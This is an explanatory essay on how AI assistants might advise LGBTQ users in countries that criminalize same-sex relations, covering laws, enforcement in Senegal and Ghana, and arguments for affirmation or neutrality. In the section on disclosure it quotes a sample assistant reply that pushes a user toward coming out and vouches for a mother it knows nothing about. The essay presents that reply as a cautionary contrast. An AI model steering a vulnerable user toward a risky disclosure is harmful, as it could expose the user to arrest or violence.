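# AI advice to LGBTQ users in countries that criminalize same-sex relations

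## The laws, how they are enforced and what users ask

Some users of AI assistants are lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer (LGBTQ) and live where same-sex relations are a crime. They may ask, "Should I tell my family?", "Is it safe to use a dating app here?" or "Can my partner and I live together?" These questions involve feelings, tact and rent anywhere, but in Dakar, unlike in Amsterdam, they also involve the risk of arrest. People disagree about whether an assistant should respond to that risk by affirming the user, staying neutral, warning of the law, or some mixture of these.

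That disagreement is hard to judge if we know only that same-sex relations are illegal in a country, because the laws differ a good deal in what they forbid and states differ in how hard they enforce them. A blackmailer can still exploit a law that the police ignore.

### What the laws punish

A criminalizing country is one that punishes consensual same-sex acts between adults, either under an explicit law or, in practice, under a vaguer offense. As of March 2023, ILGA World, the international federation of LGBTI organizations, counted 62 United Nations member states with explicit laws and two more that punished same-sex relations under other laws (ILGA World, 2023).

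Even the explicit laws are often unclear about what they forbid. *#OUTLAWED*, a set of maps from Human Rights Watch, sorts them by the offense they name. "Buggery" means anal sex, and "sodomy" means anal or oral sex. On paper, both offenses also apply to different-sex couples, but police very rarely arrest them for either. Most former British colonies punish "carnal knowledge against the order of nature" or "gross indecency", and "gross indecency" is broad enough to cover any intimacy between men. Other codes punish "debauchery". Many countries punish only men, but at least 38 have laws that apply regardless of the partners' sex or that explicitly name women. At least nine have national laws against forms of gender expression, such as "posing as" the opposite sex, so a transgender woman may be breaking a law that a cisgender gay person is not.

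The punishments run from fines to death. In March 2023, ILGA World listed six states where the law prescribes death for consensual same-sex acts: Brunei, Iran, Mauritania, Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Nigeria (in twelve of its provinces). Later that year Uganda passed an Anti-Homosexuality Act with a death penalty for "aggravated homosexuality", a category that includes "serial offenders". Human Rights Watch also lists Qatar but omits Nigeria. The Advocate, in *61 countries still criminalize homosexuality in some form*, adds Afghanistan, where the Taliban's reading of religious law allows execution.

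In some countries, including Nigeria, the law on same-sex relations varies by region. Indonesia has no nationwide ban, but some jurisdictions within the country prohibit them. If an Indonesian user gives only her nationality, an assistant cannot determine whether her relationship is a crime.

Some states also criminalize advocating for, supporting or financing LGBTQ people or organizations. These "promotion offenses" can apply to people who have never had a same-sex partner. Senegal has created one, and Burkina Faso now bans LGBTQ expression. Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus restrict speech about LGBTQ topics but do not punish same-sex acts. Since Russia declared the LGBTI movement an "extremist organisation", its authorities have raided dozens of clubs and charged people with extremism. Users can therefore have reason to be careful even in countries that do not appear on any list of criminalizing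 states.

A duty to report, which obliges ordinary citizens to tell the police about offenses they know of, is rarer. Ghana's parliament has put one into a bill. It bears directly on the question about the family, because a mother who learns that her son has a boyfriend would be legally required to report him.

### How many countries, and which way the number is moving

ILGA World's June update, *Pride Month* (2026), counted 65 UN member states that criminalize consensual same-sex acts. Outright International's *Global Map* also counted 65 in January, and traced the laws of 48 of them to colonial origins or influence. Equaldex's *Homosexual activity* gives 60 countries, The Advocate 61 and Human Rights Watch at least 67.

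The counts differ partly because some are older. The Human Rights Watch list still includes Namibia, Dominica and Saint Lucia, which no longer criminalize same-sex relations, and omits Mali, Iraq and Burkina Faso, which now do. The counts also differ in what they include. The same list includes the Gaza Strip, which is not a UN member state, and a count that leaves out countries that punish same-sex relations only in practice will be lower. These differences should matter little to a user, who needs to know the law where she lives.

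The sources also differ on whether the number of criminalizing countries is rising. ILGA World says it grew in 2025 for the first time in almost a decade. Salerno's *LGBTQ rights update*, a survey for the news site Erasing 76 Crimes, finds no net change that year, with two countries added and two removed. The difference is probably due to Niue, a small Pacific island state outside the UN. Salerno counts its repeal, but ILGA World would not, because it counts only UN members.

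Four recent changes show how differently the law can move:

- Burkina Faso criminalized same-sex relations for the first time in its history.
- Trinidad and Tobago went back. Its High Court had struck down the old law in 2018, and a later ruling reversed that decision. An appeal is pending before the Privy Council in London, the country's final court, and Salerno expects no result until 2027 or later.
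- Saint Lucia decriminalized.
- Botswana removed the last colonial-era provisions from its statutes, more than six years after its courts had first struck them down.

Salerno adds that three of the countries that dropped their laws in 2024 and 2025 are microstates, while most of those that adopted such laws are much larger, so the number of people under threat can grow even when the number of countries with these laws stays the same.

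An AI assistant that answers from its training without looking up the current law could easily tell a user in Saint Lucia that he is committing a crime or a user in Burkina Faso that she isn't. The second mistake is worse, but the first could also do harm if it kept someone from going to the police after an assault.

### Law on the books and law in use

Nobody can tell from a statute alone how likely an arrest is. *Our Identities Under Arrest* (Botha, 2021) surveyed enforcement worldwide for ILGA World. For the second edition, in 2023, the organization reviewed more than a thousand cases from two decades in which police or courts had acted against people for same-sex acts or gender expression. It published the main findings in *New report highlights severe spikes in arrests and prosecutions* (2023).

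ILGA World found evidence of enforcement in at least 32 UN member states in the first six months of 2023. That is about half the number that had criminalizing laws (63 in November 2023), but the comparison is rough because police also target LGBTQ people in some places that have no explicit law. Prison terms ran from a couple of months to 30 years. ILGA World used the word "possibly" when it listed the death penalty among current punishments.

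For an assistant, the most important finding is that prosecutions are a poor indicator of enforcement. Police may detain someone, beat him, take a bribe and release him without the case ever reaching court. Many victims don't complain because they fear being abused again, and formal records are often closed or don't exist. Telling a user that there have been no prosecutions in their country, even where true, is therefore weaker reassurance than it sounds.

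The risk also varies from person to person. According to Lucas Ramón Mendos, ILGA World's research manager, people are far more likely to be targeted for how they look or behave than for a verifiable sexual act. Money can help a person escape. A rich man with conventional manners and a poor transgender woman may face very different risks under the same article of the penal code, and an assistant that has only a typed question usually can't tell which of them is asking.

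ILGA World is an advocacy organization, and its findings cover only the cases that came to light. It believes the true numbers may be much higher. These cases can show that arrests happen, and how, but not how likely they are, because nobody knows how many people used a dating app or shared a flat in the same months and came to no harm. An assistant therefore has no basis for giving a user a probability of arrest.

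Even a good estimate might become outdated. Botha warned in 2023 that countries with a reputation for being "safe" or "quiet" had changed on short notice, often after a rise in hate speech by politicians, religious leaders and the media. She listed Senegal and Ghana among the countries where there had been attempts to toughen the law.

### Senegal

Senegal has criminalized same-sex acts since 1965. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Bassirou Diomaye Faye, now president, and Ousmane Sonko, later his prime minister, promised tougher laws. Security forces detained at least five men in the Thiès region in December 2025 and twelve in Dakar in February 2026, on charges that included "acts against nature" and intentional transmission of HIV. On March 11, parliament amended article 319 of the penal code by 135 votes to none, with three abstentions.

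Human Rights Watch (2026) interviewed 39 people in Senegal in May and published its findings in October. The interviewees included five people who had been in detention, four health professionals, two lawyers and 15 members of the country's queer community. The amendment doubled the maximum prison term for same-sex conduct from five years to ten and raised the fines to as much as 10 million CFA francs (about US$17,000). It also made it an offense to promote homosexuality or to support or finance LGBT people or organizations. The penalty is up to seven years in prison, and a court can add a fine of between 500,000 and 5 million CFA francs. Judges may not suspend these sentences or go below the minimum. The wording leaves unclear what counts as "supporting" a person, so a friend who lends a couple her spare room might reasonably worry that the law applies to her.

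The African Forum for the Defense of Human Rights, a Senegalese group known by its French initials RADDHO, recorded at least 212 people arrested between February and July. The HIV Justice Network, which campaigns against HIV-related prosecutions, put the number for the same period at more than 300. Human Rights Watch could not verify a total. Even the lower figure comes to more than one arrest a day, under a law that was already sixty years old. A single gendarmerie unit, at Keur Massar on the eastern side of Dakar, made most of the arrests in RADDHO's data, which suggests that a person's risk depended heavily on where in the country they were.

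Officials said they found suspects through phones they had already seized, allegations by third parties and raids on private premises. Each method bears on one of the user's questions, since the phone may hold a dating app, the third party may be a relative, and the premises may be the flat that two men share.

Prosecutors also charged 82 of those arrested with "voluntary HIV transmission", but a court dismissed these charges in August. In the meantime, according to people Human Rights Watch spoke to, the authorities had tested detainees for HIV without their informed consent and used the results to justify further charges or longer detention, although Senegal's 2010 HIV law guarantees consent and confidentiality. One doctor in Dakar estimated that a third of patients no longer came to their HIV treatment appointments, and health professionals more generally told the organization that the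 forced tests were putting people off both testing and care. Regular testing is still sound medical advice in Dakar, but a user there will also want to know who sees the result.

An arrest could ruin someone even without a conviction. After the press published their personal details, people faced rejection by their families, threats and violence. Human Rights Watch suspected leaks because the details closely matched the investigators' files. Finding a lawyer also became harder. One lawyer in Dakar said that colleagues and relatives had urged him not to take such cases, since people in Senegal associate lawyers with the causes they represent.

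### Ghana

Ghana also has a law against same-sex relations, inherited from British rule, but the authorities have prosecuted few people, if any, under it. Africanews, in *Ghana approves sweeping anti-LGBTQ law* (2026), calls prosecutions "rare", while allAfrica's *Ghana Parliament Approves 'Anti-LGBTQ' Law, Awaiting President's Signature* says there have been none. Given what ILGA World found about prosecutions, neither statement shows that gay Ghanaians have been left alone.

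On May 29, 2026, Ghana's parliament passed the Human Sexual Rights and Family Values Bill. An earlier parliament passed a version in 2024, but it lapsed because President Nana Akufo-Addo left office without signing it. The new bill sets up to three years in prison for same-sex relations and, in most reports, three to five years for promoting, sponsoring or intentionally supporting LGBTQ activities. *Ghana's anti-LGBTQ+ bill forces high-stakes reckoning over national sovereignty and foreign aid* (MyJoyOnline) gives up to ten years for promotion, and the reports don't explain the difference. The bill exempts lawyers, journalists and health workers, so a doctor or lawyer could still help an LGBTQ person without fear of punishment. In that respect it is milder than Senegal's practice.

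In other ways the bill goes further than the Senegalese amendment. According to MyJoyOnline, it punishes identifying as gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender or queer with up to three years in prison, regardless of any sexual act, and it includes the duty to report. The International Commission of Jurists, in *Ghana* (2026), objects that the bill would criminalize people whose LGBTI identity is "real or imputed", so a false rumor might be enough. Under such a law, telling your mother "I'm gay" could amount to a confession that she is required to report.

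The bill was still not law in early November 2026. In early June the Speaker, Alban Bagbin, had told members to reconsider it because its passage had not fully complied with the standing orders, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). During the reconsideration, the minority asked for prison terms of three to five years for same-sex acts themselves. The bill's sponsor, Samuel Nartey George, wanted to keep a term of two to three years. He replied that "the real intent of this has been against the promotion" and that some people who engage in the acts are victims who need rehabilitation, according to Adogla-Bessa's *Sam George Rejects Minority Push for 3 to 5-Year Jail Terms*. De Barros (2026), in *Ghana's Anti-LGBTQ+ Bill*, reported on November 7 that parliament still had to correct errors in the text, rescind its May vote and vote again. The majority leader, James Agalga, promised that the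 corrected bill would "absolutely" reach President John Mahama that month. Mahama has indicated that he supports it.

A user in Accra who asks about coming out may therefore have to live with the result under a different law. If the bill passes after she tells someone her sexual orientation or gender identity, she can't take the disclosure back. An answer that said only that the old law is rarely enforced would be accurate, but it would omit the bill, which is the fact most likely to change her mind.

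### Where the danger comes from

So far this section has mostly covered danger from the state, and legal warnings tend to cover only that. But police are one of four sources of danger, and they may not be the most immediate one for a given user.

Relatives are another danger. They can throw a young person out, cut off money or turn violent, even when no law is involved. They may learn of a user's orientation or identity from the user or through outing, when someone else reveals it without consent. The leaks in Senegal outed people in this way and show how one danger can lead to another. Police files reached the newspapers and, through them, the families, while allegations by third parties had been bringing suspects to the police in the first place. A duty to report would strengthen the link between these dangers. MyJoyOnline quotes people in Ghana who say, "We live in fear of snitches."

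Blackmailers can use a law against same-sex acts as a threat even if it isn't enforced. Where such a law exists, a man whose date robs him can't easily report the robbery without exposing himself, and the robber knows it. Extortion by police appears throughout the cases that ILGA World reviewed. So does entrapment, which means luring someone into a meeting or an incriminating message in order to arrest, rob or blackmail him. The victim may not be able to tell an officer from a criminal until they meet, so an answer to "Is it safe to use a dating app here?" has to cover both. Some governments also target the apps themselves. Malaysia, for example, has blocked the websites of several dating apps with LGBTQ users.

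Human Rights Watch notes in *#OUTLAWED* that laws the police rarely enforce are still used to justify discrimination and make it harder to get jobs, health care and police protection. After Uganda passed its 2023 act, ILGA World recorded a rise in evictions as well as arrests. Two women who want to rent a flat together in a country with an old, rarely enforced law may well have more to worry about from the landlord than from the police.

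The right precautions depend on which of the four a user is facing. A plausible account of who her flatmate is may help a woman who fears her landlord, but it does nothing for someone whose messages are on a phone the police already have. The advice can also conflict, since a trusted relative who knows the truth might protect the user from a blackmailer or might inform on them.

### Affirmation, neutrality and warning

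Affirmation means telling users that their orientation or identity is not a fault. It does not by itself recommend coming out or any other act, though in everyday speech "affirming" someone often means encouraging them to come out. An assistant can tell a frightened nineteen-year-old in Dakar that there is nothing wrong with him without advising him on whether to tell his father.

Neutrality means giving facts without taking a side on the morality of same-sex relations. A neutral assistant would explain article 319 and what people in the user's position have experienced. If the user asked whether being gay is wrong, it would describe what different people and traditions believe and leave the judgment to him. Refusing to discuss the subject differs from neutrality because it also withholds the facts.

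Warning means telling the user about the legal and other dangers of what he is considering. A warning can be general ("same-sex relations are illegal in Senegal") or specific to the plan ("police there have made arrests on the word of third parties, so it matters who else your cousin might tell"). General warnings are easier to get right but probably less useful, since someone who grew up in Senegal is likely to know them already.

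An assistant can warn a user about the risk of arrest while either affirming the user's sexuality or staying neutral on whether being gay is wrong. For example, it could say, "There is nothing wrong with you, and telling your uncle could get you arrested," or give the same warning without the first clause. Affirmation and neutrality are harder to combine, because an assistant that says being gay is no fault has taken a side on the moral question. It could still leave the decision about telling the uncle entirely to the user.

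## The case for affirming the user

People who favor affirmation want an assistant to tell a gay man in Dakar, as it would tell one in Amsterdam, that there is nothing wrong with being gay. They accept that the police in Dakar could arrest him, but they see the danger as coming from the law and the people around him. They therefore think the assistant should be careful about what he does without being evasive about his being gay. They base their case on human rights law, medicine, psychology and the isolation of many of these users.

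### Human rights law

A country's ban on same-sex relations can itself violate human rights law, so an assistant that affirms a user there is not simply disregarding the law. The main precedent is the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Toonen v. Australia* (1994). The committee, a body of experts, oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that Senegal has also joined.

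Nicholas Toonen, a gay activist in Tasmania, challenged two sections of the state's criminal code that banned all sexual contact between men, even in private. No one had been prosecuted under them since 1984. Tasmania's government argued that the laws helped to prevent the spread of HIV and that moral questions were for each country to decide. The committee rejected both arguments. It saw no evidence that criminalization helped to control HIV, and it noted Australia's view that such laws drive people at risk underground. It also reasoned that if moral questions were solely a domestic concern, states could shield many intrusive laws from its scrutiny. It concluded that the laws arbitrarily interfered with Toonen's privacy even though nobody was enforcing them, because a policy of not prosecuting did not guarantee that prosecutions would not resume. It also read the treaty's reference to discrimination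 by "sex" as including sexual orientation.

Australia responded with a federal law that in effect decriminalized sex between consenting adults nationwide, and Tasmania later amended its code, according to Remedy Australia, which follows up such decisions. The committee has since "repeatedly held" that criminalization violates the covenant, Human Rights Watch says, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has called on Senegal and other member states to protect sexual minorities. The Yogyakarta Principles, which a group of human rights experts published in 2007, apply existing law to gender identity as well as sexual orientation. This matters to transgender users, whom Toonen's case did not cover. However, the principles are the experts' interpretation of the law, not a treaty.

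Toonen's case was easy in some respects. Australia's federal government conceded that the laws violated his privacy, every other Australian state had repealed similar laws, and Tasmanians were divided. The committee took the lack of enforcement as a sign that Tasmania did not consider the laws essential to its morals. None of this is true of Senegal, where parliament toughened the law with no votes against and the police are enforcing it. But the committee's refusal to leave morals entirely to each country also applies to Senegal, as does its point about HIV, which the missed clinic appointments in Dakar seem to support.

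These decisions are addressed to states and don't oblige an assistant to say anything. They also support a narrower claim than "there is nothing wrong with you." A right to privacy protects conduct that others may think immoral, and a devout person can believe same-sex relations are sinful and still oppose imprisoning anyone for them. One committee member, Bertil Wennergren, came closer to affirmation in a separate opinion, arguing that criminalization is itself discrimination, even when it is not enforced, because it denies gay people equality before the law. His colleagues thought it unnecessary to decide that point.

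An assistant can therefore accurately tell a user in Dakar that the UN's Human Rights Committee considers such laws a violation of her rights. It shouldn't imply that this will protect her. Toonen told the committee that he lost his job at the Tasmanian AIDS Council in July 1993, after the state government threatened to cut the council's funding unless it dismissed him. The committee ruled in his favor nine months later.

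### Medicine

The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its diagnostic manual in 1973, and the World Health Organization removed it from the International Classification of Diseases in 1990. The WHO moved transgender identity out of the chapter on mental disorders only in the edition it adopted in 2019. Supporters of affirmation therefore regard "you are not ill" as a medical fact. They argue that an assistant shouldn't change that answer to suit local opinion, just as it wouldn't change its account of malaria.

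*Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations* (Meyer, 2003) reviewed the evidence and found that gay people have higher rates of depression and anxiety. This is an obvious objection to affirming them, but Meyer argued that it has no bearing on whether homosexuality is a disorder. Poor people also have higher rates of depression, and poverty is not a mental illness. Meyer quotes Marmor, who wrote in 1980 that it would be surprising if people whom society treats with contempt did not suffer for it.

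Meyer also says that what counts as a disorder depends on a scientific and social consensus that can change, so whether homosexuality is an illness is not quite a simple matter of fact. An assistant would be most accurate if it said that the leading medical authorities do not regard homosexuality as an illness. That is enough to answer an uncle who wants to send his nephew for a cure, or the sponsor of Ghana's bill, who has said that some people need rehabilitation. It doesn't answer a pastor who calls homosexuality a sin, because a sin doesn't have to be an illness.

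### Minority stress

The psychological argument is that condemnation makes people ill and that an assistant should not add to it. It rests largely on Meyer's model of "minority stress," the strain that members of a stigmatized group bear on top of ordinary troubles such as losing a job or a parent. The causes in the model range from external to internal.

Meyer's account starts with acts of prejudice, such as an assault, a dismissal or an arrest. These can happen to people however they see themselves, so neighbors may attack a woman they take for a lesbian even if she would never call herself one. After experiencing or hearing of such an act, she begins to expect rejection and to watch other people for signs of it. This constant watching is tiring and can continue without any new incident. In Ross's 1985 study of gay men in several cultures, which Meyer cites, anticipated rejection predicted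 distress better than actual bad experiences did. She may also conceal her orientation, which can protect her but is also stressful. Finally, she may come to believe the negative things others say about people like her. Meyer calls this internalized homophobia, and it can hurt her even if nobody mistreats her or knows her orientation.

In Meyer's model, each of these raises the risk of poor mental health, including depression, drug or alcohol problems and thoughts of suicide. Support from others and self-acceptance lower it. Hershberger and D'Augelli, for example, found in 1995 that family support and self-acceptance lessened the effects of antigay abuse on lesbian, gay and bisexual adolescents.

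The evidence is good but incomplete. Some of the studies that Meyer reviewed compare gay and straight people. In one group of 21-year-olds in New Zealand, the odds of having had major depression were about four times as high for those who were gay, lesbian or bisexual, but there were only 28 of them, and the margin of error runs from just under two times to more than nine. Such studies can show a difference but, as Meyer points out, researchers usually infer that stress caused it. Other studies measure the stress directly and find that people with more of it are worse off. *Minority Stress and the Health of Sexual Minorities* (2013) reports that people who had been through a stressful event related to prejudice were three times as likely to have had a serious physical health problem. Some of the causation could still run the other way, at least for internalized stigma, because depression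 makes people think badly of themselves.

Most of this research comes from rich countries with fairly tolerant laws, but the model does seem to apply elsewhere. *You'll Be Chased Away*, a study of gay and bisexual men in Kenya, where same-sex relations are a crime, calls it a useful tool despite its American origin. *Health disparities in one of the world's most progressive countries*, a review of research from the Netherlands, shows that mental health gaps persist even under friendly laws. It also describes how researchers have extended the model to transgender and nonbinary people, for whom not having their gender affirmed by others is itself a source of stress.

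If Meyer's model is right, an assistant can do little about most of these causes, because it can't stop a policeman or a landlord. It might help with internalized stigma. But it shouldn't try to change a user's expectation of rejection where that expectation is accurate. Watching what he says around his cousins puts a psychological strain on a man in Dakar, but it may keep him out of prison. The psychological argument therefore supports telling him that he isn't at fault, but not that people will probably be kinder than he fears. Meyer's evidence also doesn't show how much a sentence from a chatbot would help, and family support is a much stronger influence.

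### A listener who does not condemn

Many users in criminalizing countries have no accepting friends, or don't know that they do, because nobody can safely express acceptance. These users may need the assistant's reassurance more than users with accepting friends do.

Meyer's distinction between personal and group resources helps explain why this matters. Some people cope better because they are tougher or more cheerful, but stigmatized groups also help their members cope by providing places where nobody looks down on them and a different account of who is at fault. Without those places, he argues, even a resourceful person copes less well. His example is the American military under "don't ask, don't tell," which discouraged gay and lesbian service members from forming ties with one another.

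Senegal's amendment goes much further, because its ban on supporting LGBT people deters those who might have offered such help. Human Rights Watch found people in hiding and others who had given up normal activities out of fear. A nineteen-year-old there who asks an assistant whether something is wrong with him may have been told all his life that there is. If the assistant replies that opinions differ, he could reasonably take this as a polite yes. Supporters of affirming him would say that neutrality may be fair in a debate but is the wrong response to someone asking about himself.

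This is probably the most persuasive of the four arguments, though it has limits. In a study by Frable, Platt and Hoey that Meyer describes, students with a stigma they could hide felt better about themselves in the company of others like them, and an assistant can't offer that company. Its mistakes are also more harmful when it is someone's only listener. If it encourages a nineteen-year-old to do something dangerous, he has no friend to talk him out of it.

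### Does affirmation push people toward disclosure?

Critics fear that an assistant that tells users to accept themselves will eventually tell them to come out. The fear has some basis in the literature behind affirmation. Meyer writes that people learn to overcome the effects of stress "through coming out," and he describes internalized homophobia as a failure of the coming-out process. In this literature, "coming out" means both accepting oneself and telling others. An assistant trained on it could easily move from encouraging self-acceptance to encouraging disclosure.

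Supporters reply that affirming a person differs from recommending an act. Suppose a man of 22 in Dakar writes that he is gay, that he hates lying to his mother and that he wonders whether to tell her. An assistant might answer:

> There is nothing wrong with you. You don't owe anyone this information, and keeping it private doesn't make you a bad son. Whether to tell her is a separate question. People in Senegal have been arrested after someone else reported them, so it's important to consider whom she might tell and whether you would have somewhere to stay if it went badly.

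Here the distinction holds. The man could accept every word and decide either way. Now compare this answer:

> There is nothing wrong with you, and you deserve to live as your true self. Hiding such a big part of who you are will only hurt you more. Your mother loves you. When you feel ready, telling her could be a huge relief.

The second answer recommends disclosure without saying "tell her," because it treats concealment as pure harm and leaves only the timing open. It also vouches for a mother the assistant knows nothing about. Praising the "courage" of people who come out can also encourage disclosure, since it suggests that those who stay silent are cowards.

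Meyer notes that people conceal their orientation either to protect themselves from real harm or out of shame. Affirmation addresses the shame without giving anyone a reason to stop protecting themselves. An assistant can say this outright, as the first answer does.

A harder version of the objection is that even the first answer might lead to more disclosure, because people who are less ashamed are more willing to talk. That may well be true, but supporters can reply that shame is a poor safeguard because it discourages disclosure to trustworthy friends as well as to blackmailers. Meyer also cites research that links internalized homophobia to self-harm and to taking risks with HIV, although one study found no such link. How frightened users actually interpret a reassuring answer is an empirical question that the distinction between a person and an act can't settle. Whether disclosure would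 then help or harm them is a separate question with its own evidence.

### Does it impose foreign values?

Another objection is that an assistant built in California should not tell Senegalese people what to think about sex. The political theorist Jack Donnelly offers a reply in *The Relative Universality of Human Rights* (2007). He concedes that human rights have not existed in all times and places, and that no single philosophical foundation for them has won general acceptance, but he still considers them universal in some more modest ways. Goodhart (2008) sets out and criticizes these in *Neither Relative nor Universal*.

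Donnelly defends universal human rights partly on practical grounds. Modern states and markets threaten people's dignity almost everywhere, and Donnelly thinks human rights are the only remedy that has proved effective. There is also a legal reason, since nearly all states have accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a political one, since people with different religions and philosophies increasingly agree on human rights. Donnelly still leaves room for local variation. Broad concepts should be much the same everywhere, but particular conceptions of them may vary more, and the ways of putting them into practice may vary most.

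The charge that these rights are foreign looks weaker in Senegal's case, because Senegal joined the covenant and ratified the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Colonial rulers also introduced many of the bans on same-sex relations. But that origin doesn't prove the bans are still foreign, since a country can make a borrowed prohibition its own just as it can a borrowed right.

Donnelly's reply doesn't settle the most contested question, which is the level at which same-sex relations belong. A Senegalese legislator could endorse privacy as a broad concept and deny that it covers sex between men in private. The Human Rights Committee has rejected that reading of the treaty, but its ruling doesn't create the agreement among religions and philosophies on which Donnelly partly relies. Even if everyone agreed that the state must not punish gay people, some could still reject what affirmation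 asserts, that being gay is not a fault.

Goodhart thinks it is a mistake to base the case for human rights on universality. For him, they are legitimate because they protect people from domination, whether by officials or by parents, husbands and religious authorities, and because anyone may have reason to use them. This fits the assistant's situation better, because the user is also Senegalese and asked the question herself. Answering her imposes nothing on her country, and it may help her resist the people who have power over her.

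The same reasoning limits what the assistant may do. A woman may believe that her faith forbids same-sex relationships and want help living by it. Those values are her own, and if the assistant keeps telling her she is mistaken, it becomes one more authority trying to run her life.

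## The case for staying neutral

People who say that an assistant should stay neutral about same-sex relations may mean that it should take no side on whether such relations are wrong, defer to what most people in the user's country think, or go by the user's own values. All three approaches sound modest, and they often lead to much the same answer in Amsterdam but to different answers in Dakar.

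Suppose a man in Senegal writes that he is a practicing Muslim and has been seeing another man for two years, and asks whether they are doing wrong. An assistant that takes no side would explain what various religious and secular thinkers hold and let him decide. An assistant that defers to the majority would tell him that people in Senegal consider it wrong and treat that as the answer. An assistant that goes by his own values would have to ask what they are. Depending on his answer, it might help him look for a reading of Islam he can live with, or help him end the relationship.

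### Deferring to the local majority

The argument for deference starts with a fair question about who is giving the advice. Nobody in Senegal chose an American company as a moral authority, and its staff won't have to live with the results of its advice. The executive board of the American Anthropological Association raised a similar worry in 1947, when the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It warned against a declaration that expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. Joanne Jang of OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*, has also conceded that no single standard for a model's behavior will please people everywhere.

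This argument rests on what philosophers call normative cultural relativism, the view that the norms of a person's culture determine what is right for that person, so outsiders should not judge. This is a stronger claim than the uncontroversial observation that cultures disagree.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known objection to this form of relativism in *Morality* (1972). The relativist says that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and then concludes that it is wrong for one society to condemn or interfere with another. But that conclusion uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to every society, which the relativist's first claim rules out. If a Californian company's own culture approved of lecturing people in other countries, the company would be right to lecture them on the relativist's premises.

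An assistant that defers to local norms must also decide whose norms count. The Wolof word *góor-jigéen*, literally "man-woman", is now an insult in Senegal, but European visitors to Dakar in the mid-twentieth century wrote that the people it referred to were a familiar and more or less accepted part of the city's social life. An assistant that deferred to Senegalese custom would have to choose between the customs of 1950 and 2026, and between the views of parliament and those of the gay Senegalese man using it. If it always chose the current majority's view, anyone who disagreed would be mistaken by definition, including people whose views later prevailed.

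The most serious weakness is that the argument about standing supports silence on the moral question, not deference to the majority. If OpenAI has no standing to tell a man in Dakar that his relationship is right, it also has none to tell him that it is wrong. Giving him the majority's view as the answer to his question would still be a moral judgment. The argument also supports giving him an accurate account of what people around him believe, which he needs anyway because his neighbors' opinions affect his safety whether or not they are correct.

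### One system speaking to very many people

A better argument for moral silence concerns scale. A priest or an aunt who tells a young man what to think about sex is one of several people he can ask. OpenAI (2025) describes its assistant as interacting with hundreds of millions of people. If the assistant leans toward one moral view, it leans the same way in all of those conversations, and its users mostly can't see this.

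This worry applies even if the view is correct. People who absorb a correct opinion from a machine may understand it less well and hold it less firmly than people who reached it through argument. And a company that claims the right to shape its users' morals can't be sure who will exercise that right later. A new owner might have different convictions, or a government might demand different ones as a condition of doing business. Gay users have more reason than most to want a general rule against moralizing by chatbots, since most of the governments likely to pressure a company about homosexuality would want it to condemn gay people.

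But an assistant also exerts influence at scale when it stays silent. If it tells every user who asks that opinions on homosexuality differ, it teaches all of them that the matter is open, whichever way they leaned before. No developer applies the principle consistently either, since none wants its assistant to be even-handed about slavery. The argument from scale therefore supports restraint on questions that are reasonably open. Supporters of affirmation and supporters of neutrality disagree about which questions those are, and the argument from scale can't settle that.

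### Going by the user's own values

Many LGBTQ people are religious, and many are attached to families and customs that don't accept them as LGBTQ. A woman in Accra may want to stay in her church. A married man in Dakar may want to stay with his wife, whom he respects, and never use a dating app. Advice that assumes they would be happier if they cared less about these things is bad advice, because it treats something they want to keep as a problem.

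The argument for neutrality is that people should decide what their lives are for, since they have to live them. An assistant can stay neutral and still have moral views, just as a good friend can think you are wrong about God and still drive you to church. Because the values come from the user, neutrality also avoids the question of whether an AI company in California has the standing to choose them.

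But people can learn their values from those who despise them. A man who says "I believe this is a sin" may be reporting a considered faith or repeating what his father shouted at him, and Meyer's account of internalized homophobia suggests that the second is common. An assistant can't reliably tell which it is from a typed message, but it can ask, "Is this something you believe yourself, or something you're afraid of?" A decent imam might ask him the same thing, and the question leaves him free to give either answer.

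*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from the current version of OpenAI's rules that addresses this problem in general terms. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model should bring up relevant information and overlooked consequences, and let the person decide. By this standard, it should not treat the faith of the devout woman in Accra as something she will grow out of, or assume that a gay man who has never mentioned religion would want to obey the local version of it.

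### Coming out as one goal among others

Critics of affirmation fear that it gradually becomes encouragement to come out. Two scholarly works strengthen that concern by questioning whether coming out is a sensible goal for everyone.

In *Re-Orienting Desire* (2002), Joseph Massad, who teaches Arab intellectual history at Columbia University, used the name "Gay International" for the Western-based organizations that campaign for gay and lesbian rights around the world. He included ILGA and the group now called Outright International, which today publish two of the standard counts of criminalizing countries. Massad argued that many men in Arab countries had sex with men without thinking it made them a particular kind of person, but that the campaigners assumed these men were really gay and spoke for them as gay. In his view, this pushed everyone to identify as either gay or straight, and drew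 the attention of police and Islamists to conduct they had mostly let pass. His main example was the Queen Boat, a floating nightclub in Cairo that police raided in 2001, after which 52 men stood trial. He argued that the Egyptian police were targeting a public, Western-style gay identity more than sex between men.

If Massad is right, an assistant can do harm through its vocabulary alone. A man might write that he sometimes sleeps with a male friend without saying that he is gay. If the assistant replies with a paragraph on "accepting your gay identity," it gives him a label that he may not want and that the police could use against him.

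Massad's critics answer that he leaves out Arabs who sincerely call themselves gay. Activists in Beirut, where the organization Helem has worked since the early 2000s, have objected to the suggestion that they are acting for the West. Senegal criminalized same-sex acts in 1965, 13 years before ILGA was founded in 1978, so the campaigners can't have provoked that law, though they may have affected how governments later used it. The Senegalese police also now find suspects through seized phones and tip-offs, including men who have never made any public claim about themselves. Massad's explanation of repression is therefore doubtful as a general account. The assistant can still follow his practical lesson about vocabulary and use the user's own words, because that lesson only requires that some users don't think of themselves as gay.

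Carlos Ulises Decena's *Tacit Subjects* (2008), a study of families, draws on interviews with gay and bisexual men who had moved from the Dominican Republic to New York. The title comes from Spanish grammar, in which a speaker can leave out the subject of a sentence because the verb shows who it is. "Voy" means "I go" without any word for "I." Some of the men's relatives similarly understood their sexuality without being told. A man might bring the same "friend" to dinner for years, and his mother might ask after the friend's health. To such a man, coming out could seem redundant or even rude.

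The men Decena studied neither hid their sexuality from their families nor disclosed it. Much advice about coming out doesn't fit them because it treats people as either open or hidden. An assistant that tells such a man he is "living a lie" misdescribes his situation, and if he comes out as a result, he may break an arrangement that was working.
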